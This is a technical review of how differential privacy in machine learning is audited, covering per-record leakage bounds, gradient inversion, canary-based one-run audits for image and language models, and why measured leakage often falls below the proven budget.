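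Bernau and colleagues want data scientists to choose ε by setting a limit on how confident an attacker can become that a record is in the data. If the attacker starts with even odds that Alice's record is included, a privacy loss of at most ε caps that confidence at 1/(1 + e^(−ε)), so a limit of 90% corresponds to an ε of 2.2. But if the noise is scaled to the clipping norm and real records move the gradient by only a fifth of that, the attacker's confidence stays far below 90%, and the model loses more accuracy than the limit requires. Bernau and colleagues instead scale the noise to the difference between the gradients of the actual dataset and a neighbouring one. In tests on three reference datasets, the confidence of an attacker who knew both the actual and neighbouring datasets and saw every update then came close to the limit.

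Scaling the noise to the local sensitivity makes the amount of noise depend on the data. In a model with a million parameters, an attacker who knows the other records can subtract their gradients and estimate the standard deviation of the noise to within about 0.07%. If Alice's unusual record raises the noise by even 1%, the attacker can tell from the noise level alone that her record was included. Differential privacy holds only when the program scales its noise to the global sensitivity or hides the local sensitivity in some other way.

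Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, leave the training and its noise unchanged and recalculate the leakage afterwards for one record x* at a time. Their guarantee covers a single pair of datasets, X and X with x* added. For a batch B and an update rule U, they measure

$$\Delta(B) = \|U(B) - U(B \cup \{x^*\})\| .$$

DP-SGD adds up clipped gradients, so this difference is the length of x*'s clipped gradient, whatever else is in the batch. With a sampling rate q and noise of standard deviation s, the leakage of one step is at most

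$$\varepsilon_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_{k=0}^{\alpha}\binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^k\exp\!\Big(\frac{\Delta^2(k^2-k)}{2s^2}\Big),$$

where α is the order of Rényi differential privacy, and a larger α gives more weight to rare, large losses. For α = 8, q = 1% and s = 1, a gradient of length 1 costs 0.00089 and a gradient of length 0.1 costs 0.0000040, about 220 times less.

A record's gradient depends on the current model, which is random. The usual composition rule adds up the worst-case privacy loss at each step, over all models that training could reach. Thudi and colleagues prove a rule that instead averages over the models training does reach, with more weight on those where the privacy loss is larger. Their rule counts the early steps more heavily, so at the start of training it can give a weaker bound than the standard analysis.

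They trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly with enough noise to prove an ε of 10. For the MNIST experiment, they added a random test image to the training set, trained ten models and calculated the image's privacy loss at each step, repeating this for 100 images. The average loss started near or above the standard privacy loss per step and fell well below it as training went on. For some images, ε was more than ten times smaller than under the standard analysis. Images that the model classified correctly usually had better privacy guarantees than misclassified ones, because an image the model has already learned produces a small gradient.

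The similarity between gradients matters more directly if training divides the summed gradients by the actual batch size rather than a fixed number, because an image whose gradient is close to the batch average then barely changes the update. For this rule, Thudi and colleagues found guarantees more than ten times better than the worst-case analysis in the middle and at the end of training, and larger batches improved them further. Developers avoid the rule because, in the worst case, adding one image to a batch of one can change the average by as much as C.

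These results are upper bounds, but Thudi and colleagues estimate the averages from about ten training runs, so a figure can be slightly too low by chance. The results also hold only for the dataset used. For example, if the hospital's data include several patients with scans like Bob's, his figure may be low because the model learned his kind of scan from them. If those patients withdraw and the hospital retrains, his gradient stays long and his figure rises. The ordinary budget would not change, because it already covers every dataset.

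Publishing the individual figures would also leak information, because they depend on the records and have no added noise. A list showing 0.4 for Alice and 6 for Bob would reveal that Bob's scan is unusual and, if it covered only the training data, that both took part. Thudi and colleagues consider an internal audit safe if the company releases only the privately trained model. If the company uses the figures to drop the least private records and retrains, the released model depends on the audit, and the original proof no longer covers the whole process.

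Auditors can still use these upper bounds internally. If an attack on one record gives a lower bound close to that record's upper bound, the attack is nearly the best possible for that record, even if both bounds are far below the model's budget.

### Auditing a single attribute

An attacker may already know that Alice is in the data and want to learn one fact about her. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, define per-attribute differential privacy with the usual inequality, but for inputs that differ in only one attribute. Clipping limits the size of the whole gradient but gives little information about how much of it a single attribute can change, so they estimate the ε of one training step by experiment.

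1. The auditor chooses a record, such as a row of the Adult census dataset, which has 14 attributes.
2. A coin toss decides whether the program replaces one attribute with a different value.
3. The program computes the gradient of the record, clips it and adds noise.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the noisy gradient and the clipped gradient of the original record. A long distance suggests that the attribute changed.
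5. After many rounds, the auditor converts the error rates into an ε with the generic formula, using the threshold that gives the highest value.

To get closer to the worst case, the team optimised the record to make its two possible gradients as far apart as possible. In 5,000 rounds, the distances for the two cases overlapped less than with a random record.

Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues compared the results with the textbook formula, using the clipping norm as the sensitivity. With a clipping norm of 4 and noise of 0.1, the formula gives an ε of about 194, while the reported ratio implies an empirical ε of about 7.4. With a clipping norm of 1.5, the formula gives about 73 and the ratio implies about 4.6. They present the gap as empirical justification for tolerating large budgets when the concern is attribute inference.

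That conclusion is too strong. In 5,000 rounds, each case occurs about 2,500 times, and an attack with a single error in 2,500 gives an ε of at most ln 2,500, or about 7.8. If the team used 5,000 rounds throughout, 7.4 is close to the highest value the experiment could produce, and the true ε could be far larger.

The distance is also a weak score, for the same reason as the length of an update. Suppose the network has 10,000 parameters, the two possible gradients are 2 apart, and the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared distances for the two cases are then about 2.8 standard deviations apart. If the auditor instead projected the noisy gradient onto the difference between the two candidates, the cases would be 20 standard deviations apart.

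The theoretical figures also have a problem, because the proof of the textbook formula covers only ε below 1. At δ = 0.00001 the formula still gives a valid upper bound for ε of about 8, but for a clipping norm of 2 and noise of 0.1 it gives 96.9, while the exact Gaussian conversion gives about 284. The experiment therefore supports a lower bound for one attribute at one step, subject to the usual bias from choosing the threshold on the same data, but it does not show that a budget of 100 is safe.

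The same team tested attacks on a property shared by a whole batch. They removed the sex column from the Adult data, drew batches of 16 people of the same sex, and had an attacker infer that sex from the noisy gradients. The attacker first had to compress the long gradient vector, either by keeping the largest value in each small group of coordinates or by using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

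| Noise (ε per step by the textbook formula) | Compression method | Area under the curve | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.9 | Largest values | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| 96.9 | Principal components | 0.98 | 72.8% |
| 6.46 | Principal components | 0.70 | 4.7% |

The area under the curve is the chance that the attack ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An auditor who tried only the first method would have concluded that the noise stopped the attack completely.

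Even the successful attack gives only a weak lower bound on ε, because all 16 people differ between the two cases. A true positive rate of 72.8% at a 1% false positive rate gives a bound of ln 72.8, or about 4.3, for the group. If replacing one person counts as one change, dividing by 16 gives a bound of about 0.27 per person.

### Rebuilding the input from its gradient

In gradient inversion, the attacker tries to recover a training example from an intercepted gradient. The attacker starts with a random image, computes the gradient that it would produce, and changes the pixels step by step to bring that gradient closer to the intercepted one:

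$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\ \|G - g(x)\|^2 .$$

Since ‖G‖² is fixed, gradient inversion amounts to searching for the image with the highest norm-difference score. The membership attacker tests one given image, whereas the inversion attacker has to search all possible images. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Gradient Leakage Attack Resilient Deep Learning*, point out that an insider could run the inversion attack in an ordinary data centre by reading gradients during training, so the threat extends beyond federated learning.

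Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, tested the attack on a small network and MNIST handwritten digits. They scored each reconstruction with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Without privacy, the reconstruction was recognisable after 200 iterations and SSIM came close to 1. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the reconstruction was indistinguishable from noise and SSIM stayed very low.

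Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested PDP-SGD, which replaces random noise with a penalty added to the training loss. It improved accuracy slightly, but the reconstructed digit was practically identical to the one from unprotected training. The penalty is a fixed function of the parameters and the input, so the gradient of a given batch contains no randomness, and an attacker who sees it can tell neighbouring batches apart with certainty. The method therefore lacks a formal guarantee, although they accept that it has one and so find the reconstruction surprising.

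A successful reconstruction is strong evidence of leakage, but a failed one can have causes unrelated to privacy. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues started from network weights known to give stable reconstructions, yet their attacks still often diverged or got stuck, and did badly on images that were larger or had several colour channels.

Noise also weakens the search much more than a membership test. Suppose one step has σ = 1, the attacker knows that the training image is one of 1,000 equally likely candidates, and the batch is certain to contain it. By the bound of Kulynych and colleagues, the attacker can pick the right image at most 1.8% of the time. An attacker who only has to say whether one given image was in the batch is right 69% of the time. When every possible image is a candidate, the search has almost no chance of success at a noise level where the membership test still works.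 At a proven ε of 8, the search returned noise instead of digits, but Nasr and colleagues' gradient canaries still came close to that limit.

To get a lower bound on ε from reconstruction, an auditor must know how likely the attacker is to succeed without the gradient. If the auditor draws the training image at random from a list of 1,000 and the attacker identifies it in 30% of trials, ε is at least ln(0.3 × 1,000), or about 5.7, before allowing for sampling error. A similarity index alone doesn't provide this baseline, so it doesn't give a bound.

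Differential privacy doesn't block gradient inversion at every noise level. Wei and Liu report that private training with constant noise can remain vulnerable if its privacy parameters are badly chosen. They recommend more noise in early rounds and less in later ones. Noise also doesn't protect against an insider who reads the raw gradients before the noise is added.

### Mutual-information scores

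The mutual information between the training data X and the gradients G is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from seeing the other:

$$I(X;G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(x,g)}{p(x)\,p(g)}\right].$$

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Privacy Risk Measurement with Privacy Tokens for Gradient Leakage*, estimate the mutual information between data and gradients to monitor leakage during training without running attacks. They compress each gradient into a short vector, which they call a privacy token. Another network learns to distinguish matching pairs of data and gradients from shuffled pairs, and its performance gives the estimate. The score is the estimate for matching pairs minus the estimate for shuffled pairs.

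The team compared this score with inversion attacks on four image networks trained without differential privacy. The table uses their Transformer-based tokens and gives reconstruction quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. A drop of 10 decibels means the mean squared error is ten times as large.

| Network | Untrained model: score | Untrained model: quality | Stage with the highest score: score | Stage with the highest score: quality | Last stage: score | Last stage: quality |
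|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.02 | 15.1 | 4.30 | 12.4 | 3.56 | 8.1 |
| AlexNet | 0.00 | 15.7 | 2.98 | 9.9 | 1.16 | 8.6 |
| Convolutional network | −0.01 | 32.3 | 6.19 | 21.0 | 5.63 | 19.3 |
| Fully connected network | 0.00 | 42.8 | 1.90 | 29.0 | 1.71 | 16.7 |

After the peak, score and quality fall together, and Meng and colleagues conclude that the score tracks what an attacker can do. But in all four networks the attack worked best on the untrained model, where the score was practically zero. They attribute this to the random initial weights, which make gradients easy to invert. The comparison isn't exact, because the score averages over batches of 20 images and the attack used the gradient of a single image, but a user who relied on the score would still have judged the gradients easiest to attack to be the safest.

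The method produces a lower bound on the mutual information, so a low value may only mean that the estimating network learned too little. In these experiments, the batch and the current model fully determined the gradient, with no added noise. The true mutual information was therefore as high as it could be at every stage, even when the estimate was near zero.

Even an exact value of mutual information would not bound ε from above, because mutual information is an average. For example, a program might publish a warning whenever a patient has a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The warning carries only about 0.011 bits of information about an average patient, but it identifies every patient with the disease, and the program has no finite ε.

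An upper bound on the mutual information is more useful, because it limits an attacker's average success through Fano's inequality, which Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues use for this purpose. If an attacker has to pick the right person from 1,000 equally likely candidates and the gradients carry at most 1 bit of information about the answer, the attacker fails at least about 80% of the time. DP-SGD's noise provides such an upper bound, but the privacy-token score does not, because it estimates the mutual information from below.

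Meng and colleagues suggest that developers can add little or no noise late in training, when their score is low. Late gradients may well be harder to invert, but a step without noise would let an attacker who knows the rest of the batch detect a record with certainty. The whole run would then have no finite ε unless δ is larger than the chance that the batch includes the record.

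## Can leakage be measured with one training run, or with none?

Comparing models trained with and without a canary takes hundreds of training runs, and for a large language model even a few extra runs may cost too much. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, from Google Research, reports that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, takes four hours on 32 specialised chips. At that rate, an audit with 500 models trained with the canary and 500 without it would use 128,000 chip-hours, almost seven times as many as the paper's entire study.

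The step-by-step audit of Nasr and colleagues avoids this problem, but it infers the whole run's leakage from individual steps. A one-run audit instead plants many canaries in one training run and measures what the whole run leaks about them.

### Many canaries in one model

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replace the repeated runs with repeated coin flips.

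1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each. Heads puts the canary in the training data, and tails leaves it out.
2. Train one model.
3. Score every canary. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses, and find the ε below which so many would be very unlikely.

The last step needs a limit on how often a guess can be right. Take δ = 0, and suppose that someone tells the auditor the result of every coin except one. Only two training sets are then possible, and they differ in a single record. Differential privacy says that the trained model is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. The coin was fair, so by Bayes' rule the odds on either result are at most e^ε to 1 once the auditor has seen the model:

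$$\Pr[\text{guess is right}] \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

An auditor guessing the coin flip that decided whether a canary was included in training can be right at most 73% of the time at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 98% at ε = 4, even if they know every other coin. Because this limit holds whatever the other coins show, the chance of getting at least a given number of r guesses right is no higher than it would be in r independent trials with this success rate. The bound is therefore valid even though canaries in one model influence one another. Earlier auditors also planted many canaries at once, but without a proof that this was sound.

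Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 85 are right. The raw odds, 85 to 15, suggest an ε of ln(85/15), or 1.73, but some of the correct guesses may be luck. If each guess had a 77.8% chance of being right, which corresponds to ε = 1.26, the auditor would get 85 or more right only 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore report with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.26. With 58 or fewer correct guesses, the auditor could not report any leakage, because random guessing would get at least 58 right more than 5% of the time. The number of guesses also limits the ε that the auditor can report, as the number of runs does in an ordinary audit. Even if every guess is right, the auditor can report an ε of at least 3.5 with 100 guesses and 5.8 with 1,000.

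When δ is above zero, the model may occasionally leak more than e^ε allows. Steinke and colleagues add a term for this to the probability of a lucky result. This term is at most 2mδ for m canaries, which is 0.02 for 1,000 canaries at δ = 0.00001, and is usually much smaller.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a wide ResNet trained privately on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 Dirac canaries, each on its own coordinate. The auditor saw every update and scored each canary by adding up the updates' projections onto its gradient. For proven budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the empirical ε was 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered test accuracy at ε = 8 only slightly, from 78% to 76%. The researchers reported the best result over several numbers of guesses without correcting for that choice, so the figures have some selection bias.

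The results were weaker when the auditor could insert only images and saw only the final model. A few canaries gave too little evidence, but the network could not memorise all of them when there were many. Adding 10,000 ordinary training images loosened the bounds further, although it had made no difference with gradient canaries.

### What abstaining gains

Even a perfect attack would do little better with this formula than the empirical 1.8, although the proven ε is 4. At δ = 0.00001, an ε of 4 corresponds to μ = 0.92 in Gaussian differential privacy. Suppose the scores of included and excluded canaries follow two bell curves 0.92 standard deviations apart, and no canary affects another. An auditor who guesses whether each of the 5,000 canaries was included, using a threshold halfway between the curves, is right 68% of the time. After allowing for chance, this certifies an ε of only 0.7.

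Most of those guesses are close to chance, because most scores fall where the curves overlap. If the auditor guesses only on the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores, about 93 of the 100 guesses are right, and the bound rises to 1.9. With only 10 guesses, the bound falls to about 1.1 even if all of them are right. The best balance between accuracy and number of guesses gives a bound far below 4 here. The formula treats the 93% accuracy as coming from a program that leaks equally about every canary, whereas a Gaussian mechanism reaches an ε of 4 only through rare, extreme scores.

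### The limits of a single run

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) examine how much leakage a one-run audit could find with the best possible canaries and guesses. They work with δ = 0 and illustrate the limits with three programs, none of which has a finite ε.

- **Name and Shame** publishes one randomly chosen record. This reveals one coin out of thousands, so an auditor who has to make many guesses is right barely more than half the time.
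- **All or Nothing** publishes the entire dataset with a small probability p, and otherwise publishes nothing. The expected accuracy is ½ + p/2, or 50.5% if p is 1%. The single run will almost certainly be one in which nothing happened.
- **XOR** publishes only whether the number of ones in its input is odd or even. Someone who knows every other bit can work out the last one. The auditor knows none of them and is right half the time.

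Differential privacy bounds the leakage about the most exposed record, from the most revealing output, to an attacker who knows all the other records. A one-run audit measures the leakage about many records, from one typical output, to someone who does not know the results of the other coin flips. Keinan and colleagues prove that these three differences account for the whole gap between the best possible accuracy and e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Letting the auditor abstain from some guesses reduces only the loss that Name and Shame illustrates, because the auditor can then focus on the most exposed canaries.

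They also prove when a one-run audit can approach the true ε. For each canary, let ℓ be the logarithm of how much likelier the observed output is with the canary in than out, averaged over the unknown coin flips. The audit can approach the true ε if and only if the number of canaries with |ℓ| close to ε grows without limit as the total number of canaries grows. Programs that process each record separately meet this condition, but programs that combine many records into a few numbers generally do not. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) gives a similar condition in terms of noise: there must be many canaries, and the program must use at least as many independent sources of randomness as there are canaries. An auditor therefore needs many runs to approach the true ε of a program that publishes a single noisy average.

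In DP-SGD, canaries do not interfere with each other if each has its own coordinate, but Keinan and colleagues found that allowing a little interference can raise the audit's lower bound on ε. They simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps, a sampling rate of 10% and a proven ε of 2, and made 100 guesses in each audit. The average bound was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight, because a larger pool contains more extreme scores. Adding more canaries lowered the bound again.

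An adaptive version of the audit removes much of this interference. After each guess, the auditor learns how that coin landed and can subtract that canary's effect before guessing the next. The audit remains valid because the limit on each guess already assumes that the auditor knows the other coins. In a one-step version of DP-SGD, the ordinary bound began to fall beyond five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive bound kept rising.

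### Using the shape of the noise

The other way to close the gap is to convert the guesses differently. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, test a whole trade-off curve f instead of one pair (ε, δ). Let p_k be the probability that exactly k of the r guesses are right. In the form that Cebere and colleagues give, any procedure that satisfies f must obey, for every K,

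$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=K}^{r} k\,p_k \;\le\; 1 - f\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=K}^{r}(r-k+1)\,p_{k-1}\right).$$

The left side is the probability that a randomly picked canary is among the correct guesses and that at least K guesses are correct. If that canary's coin had landed the other way, the same guess would be wrong and the total would be one lower. The sum on the right is the probability of that outcome. The trade-off curve limits how far the two probabilities can differ, because the datasets differ in only one record. The auditor can start from K = r and work down to check whether the observed number of correct guesses is plausible under f.

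*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method and the original one are loose even for a plain Gaussian mechanism, whose proven ε is known to be exact. It attributes the looseness to how the methods treat abstention. The 100 most confident guesses out of 5,000 are not typical guesses, but the auditor can analyze them with standard formulas for order statistics, which are a sample's values ranked by size. In the example above, the auditor can use these formulas to find the μ that would make the 100 most confident guesses right 93% of the time. Before any margin for chance, that μ is 0.92, which corresponds to the true ε of 4. The paper reports tight results for the Gaussian mechanism with and without random sampling. Its method can reuse the guesses from an existing audit, and its results depend much less on how many guesses the auditor keeps.

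Agrawal and colleagues use each canary's score directly instead of guessing whether the canary was in the data, because a guess records only which side of a threshold the score fell on. The score is the sum of the canary's projections over the run, as described in the section on gradients. The auditor fits one bell curve to the scores of the canaries that were in the data and another to the rest, then works out a region of plausible values for the two means and two standard deviations. The auditor reports the smallest ε for any pair of curves in that region.

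They compared the three conversions on a CIFAR-10 network with 5,000 canaries and a proven ε of 8. The table shows the empirical ε for three average batch sizes.

| Method | Batch of 1,024 | Batch of 2,048 | Batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting guesses, with (ε, δ) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Counting guesses, with a whole trade-off curve | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Fitting two bell curves | 4.5 | 6.1 | 6.7 |

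The fitted curves gave a higher bound with 100 canaries than the other methods did with almost 2,500. Smaller batches weaken the signal because each canary takes part in fewer steps. Unlike the step-by-step audit, this audit puts the canaries through the program's own random sampling, so the result reflects how often the program uses a record.

The gain depends on assumptions that the guessing audit does not need. Agrawal and colleagues' bound holds if the scores follow bell curves, whereas Steinke and colleagues' holds for any training algorithm and any score. Agrawal and colleagues prove that DP-SGD scores approximately follow bell curves when the canary always has the full clipped length and ordinary examples contribute nothing in its direction. Their method therefore suits auditors who can insert gradients and watch every update. For their settings, they estimate that the approximation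 changes the probability of a score beyond four standard deviations by about 0.00000002, far less than δ.

That estimate assumes the idealised model of the scores, and 5,000 canaries are too few to check the model in the extreme tail, on which ε depends. The confidence region is a weaker point. Agrawal and colleagues build it by resampling the scores, which gives the stated confidence only approximately. Their alternative has an exact guarantee under the Gaussian model, but it gives lower bounds.

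### Canaries for language models

Gradient canaries carry over directly to language models, but an auditor who can insert only text canaries has the new problem of finding sentences that the model will memorise and would not learn from the rest of the data.

The simplest text canaries are tokens that occur nowhere else in the data, which are roughly equivalent to gradients on their own coordinates. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) describes an audit of Gemma 2 after private fine-tuning on PersonaChat, a set of conversations. The canaries were tokens in the model's vocabulary that never appear in PersonaChat. In 2025, Panda and colleagues proposed rare bigrams, which pair two tokens that each occur once in the data but never next to each other.

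Hu and colleagues used Panda and colleagues' method, with "new token" canaries, to audit their privately fine-tuned GPT-2 models. With full fine-tuning, the audited ε was mostly above 1. With LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to a frozen model, the audit did not always find a meaningful value. This matters in practice because LoRA needs fewer computing resources and is the more common way to adapt a large model. A LoRA-tuned model may be unable to learn strings that are too unusual, and the audit then reveals little about text that it can learn.

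The Google team looked for canary text somewhere between strange and ordinary. They prompted the original model to write plausible internal emails for an energy company at a raised temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. At a temperature of 0.8, the canaries read like real messages about propane deliveries. At 2, they begin like emails and then turn into fragments of several languages. As the temperature rises without limit, they approach uniformly random tokens. The auditor needs no private data to write them, so anyone may read them during development.

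The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on about 466,000 Enron emails, replacing some of them with 3,000 canaries and holding back another 3,000 for comparison. Each canary's score was its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the original model. The subtraction removes the advantage of text that would be likely under any model. They compared the generated canaries with random tokens, tiled rare bigrams, unused real emails, real openings with generated endings, and a template filled with invented personal details.

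High-temperature canaries gave the strongest membership signal at every number of repetitions. Canaries made of random tokens did poorly unless each appeared 30 times. For reconstruction, in which the attacker supplies the first 50 tokens and asks the model for the next 10, temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best.

The best temperature also depended on how much the model could learn. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the strongest canaries came from temperatures of 1 or below at LoRA rank 4 (the rank sets the size of the added matrices), 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning and ten copies of each canary, every type above temperature 1, including random tokens, was perfectly detectable. An auditor who picks canaries without considering the training method may therefore attribute weak detection to the data or the privacy protection when the cause is the model's limited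 capacity.

These are estimates of μ, not certified bounds, because the team reported the highest value over many thresholds. Each canary had ten copies, so the estimates apply to a secret that occurs ten times.

Most of the experiments used ordinary training, but the team also ran DP-SGD on the smaller model with one copy of each canary and a noise multiplier of 1/256. The square-root rule gives a proven μ of about 13,000 for a record that takes part in every step and about 570 for one that takes part in five. Both guarantees are practically worthless. Yet when the model reached the same quality as one trained without privacy, only the generated canaries showed a μ above 1.35, the level at which an attacker finds 75% of members with 25% false positives. An auditor using any of the older canaries would have seen no cause for concern.

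### Auditing synthetic data

Some organisations fine-tune a model on private data and release only text that the model generates, so an attacker cannot query the model for the probability of a canary. An earlier attack builds a table of how often each token follows another in the released text, and uses it to score the canaries. The attack detects little leakage if the model does not repeat phrases from the canaries.

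The Google team instead fine-tuned a second copy of Gemma 3 12B on 100,000 generated emails and scored the canaries with that copy. The idea is that a canary may slightly shift word choice or topics across the whole dataset without appearing in any email, and training accumulates these small shifts in the weights. The table shows the results with ten copies of each canary.

| Canary type | Estimated μ, token table | Estimated μ, second model | Canaries found by the second model at 1% false positives |
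|---|---|---|---|
| Unused real emails | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Real openings with generated endings | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17.2% |
| Generated, temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| Generated, temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.4% |

With three copies of each canary, the second model's estimates fell to between 0.26 and 0.70. Access to the fine-tuned model gave a much stronger attack in all cases, so releasing only the synthetic text provided some protection. The amount of protection probably depends on how much text the organisation releases, but the team tested only one amount. Training the second model took as much computation as the original fine-tuning.

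### Audits without any training run

An outsider with only the finished model cannot randomly choose which examples go into training, so the audit by Cebere and colleagues compares examples known to be in the training data (members) with examples known to be outside it (non-members). For example, Wikipedia pages that predate the model can serve as members, and texts written after its release as non-members.

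But the members and non-members usually differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. Cebere and colleagues imagine a program that ignores its training data and always gives the same output, so its true ε is 0. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, an attacker can tell them apart by their vocabulary and topics. If the attacker is right 95% of the time, the one-run formula gives an ε of ln(95/5), or about 2.9, instead of 0.

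To separate the two sources of information, they use the propensity score π(x), the probability that an example with content x is a member, judged without looking at the model. After someone has seen the model, the log-odds that x is a member have two parts:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr[\text{member}\mid x,\theta]}{\Pr[\text{non-member}\mid x,\theta]} = \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} + \ln\frac{p(\theta\mid x,\text{member})}{p(\theta\mid x,\text{non-member})} .$$

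The model can contribute at most ε to the total. The rest comes from the content of the example, and the audit must not count it as leakage.

The global correction subtracts the most that content alone could contribute. If every π(x) is between 0.2 and 0.8, that is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. An audit that finds a total of 2.9 can then attribute only about 1.5 to the model. This is safe but wasteful, because one group of easily recognised examples determines the deduction for all the others.

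The pointwise correction discards guesses at random, according to how easy they were. In the version for Gaussian differential privacy, the auditor keeps a guess with probability

$$b(x) = e^{-\left|\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}\right|} .$$

The auditor always keeps a guess about an example with π = 0.5, keeps it a quarter of the time at π = 0.8, and keeps it about 1% of the time at π = 0.99. After this thinning, the chance that a guess is both kept and correct is no higher than the bound the one-run audit uses when the sets do not differ. The auditor can therefore use the same calculation, but with a smaller sample.

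Cebere and colleagues first tested both corrections on a noisy sum with a known μ of 2/3. As they made the content of members and non-members more different, the uncorrected audit's estimate rose above the true value, while both corrected estimates stayed below it. The audit with the global correction soon detected almost no leakage, while the one with the pointwise correction kept detecting it until the difference became large.

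They then audited a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using passages written by a separate GPT-2 model as the non-members. The table shows the lower bounds on μ at three points in training. The corrected column gives the range over six ways of estimating the propensity score.

| Passes over the data | No correction | Pointwise correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17–0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50–0.58 |
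| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 |

The uncorrected figures are more than twice as high and are not valid bounds. The corrected figures still rise as training continues. The passages are the same at all three points, so the rise must come from the model, which was overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the corrected bounds were between 0.58 and 0.62 for an image classifier trained from scratch and below 0.09 for one with only its final layer trained.

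The method fails when members and non-members are too different. Earlier researchers had compared Enron emails, which were in the training data of the Pythia language models, with a collection of spam-filter test emails. Classifiers that never saw the model could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.98, and the corrected bound fell to zero. Realistic synthetic images can have the same problem. Cebere and colleagues first tried CIFAR-10 images from an existing generator, but propensity classifiers separated them from real photographs with an area under the curve of at least 0.91. They had to build a new generator before the audit could detect any leakage.

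A corrected bound depends on the accuracy of the propensity score. If the classifier misses a difference between the sets, the audit attributes it to the model, and the bound can be too high. If the classifier exaggerates the difference, the bound is only lower than it could be. Nobody can prove that a propensity score is good enough, so Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing it for others to challenge and computing it from features that do not come from the audited model. They also account for estimation error by resampling, which is exact only in the limit of large samples.

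An audit can also understate leakage, even when the member and non-member sets are perfectly matched. One dataset of wildlife photographs includes consecutive frames of the same animal. If one frame is in the training data and the next is a non-member, the model responds similarly to both, and the audit may find little leakage from a model that has memorised its data. A developer who knows which examples an auditor will use as non-members could produce the same result deliberately, by training on them or on close copies.

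## Why is measured leakage often below the budget?

Attacks on a finished DP-SGD model usually reveal much less than the budget allows. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) report that earlier results gave an ε of about 2 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with a proven ε of 8 in both cases.

Measured leakage can fall below the budget for three reasons. The attack may be too weak to detect leakage that is there, in which case the model is no safer than its budget suggests. The attacker may have less access than the proof assumes, for instance because the developer publishes only the final model. The canary and the other training records may also be more ordinary than the worst case the proof covers. Limited access and ordinary data can make the true ε smaller, but only against attackers who lack that access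 and only for people whose records are ordinary.

An auditor can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

- To test for a weak attack, keep the access and the data fixed and improve the canary, the score or the number of training runs. If the measured ε rises, the earlier audit missed some leakage.
- To test for limited access, keep the canary and the data fixed and reveal the intermediate models, with a score that makes full use of them.
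- To test for ordinary data, keep the access fixed and replace a crafted canary with a real record, or a specially built dataset with a normal one.

Experiments like these can prove that a gap is not real by closing it, but if a gap remains, someone may still find a better attack later. Proving that a gap is real requires proving a smaller upper bound on leakage for the weaker attacker or the particular data.

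### Six attackers of increasing power

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) compared six attackers on small networks trained with DP-SGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase. It used the generic formula, mostly with 1,000 trials, so most of the attacks could not have certified an ε above 5.6. The paper gives exact figures for only a few settings, and the budgets and datasets differ between rows, so the last column is a rough guide.

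| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker inserts | Measured ε | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Outputs of the final model | A random ordinary record | 0.31 at a proven 4 (CIFAR-10) | 8% |
| Static poisoning | Outputs of the final model | One altered record | – | Roughly 10% |
| Intermediate poisoning | Every model | One altered record | 0.25 at a proven 2 (Purchase) | 13% |
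| Adaptive poisoning | Every model | A new altered record at each step | 0.37 at a proven 2 (Purchase) | 19% |
| Gradient | Every model | A gradient | 0.3 at a proven 1 | 30% |
| Whole dataset | Every model | A gradient and all the other records | 3.6 at a proven 4 | 90% |

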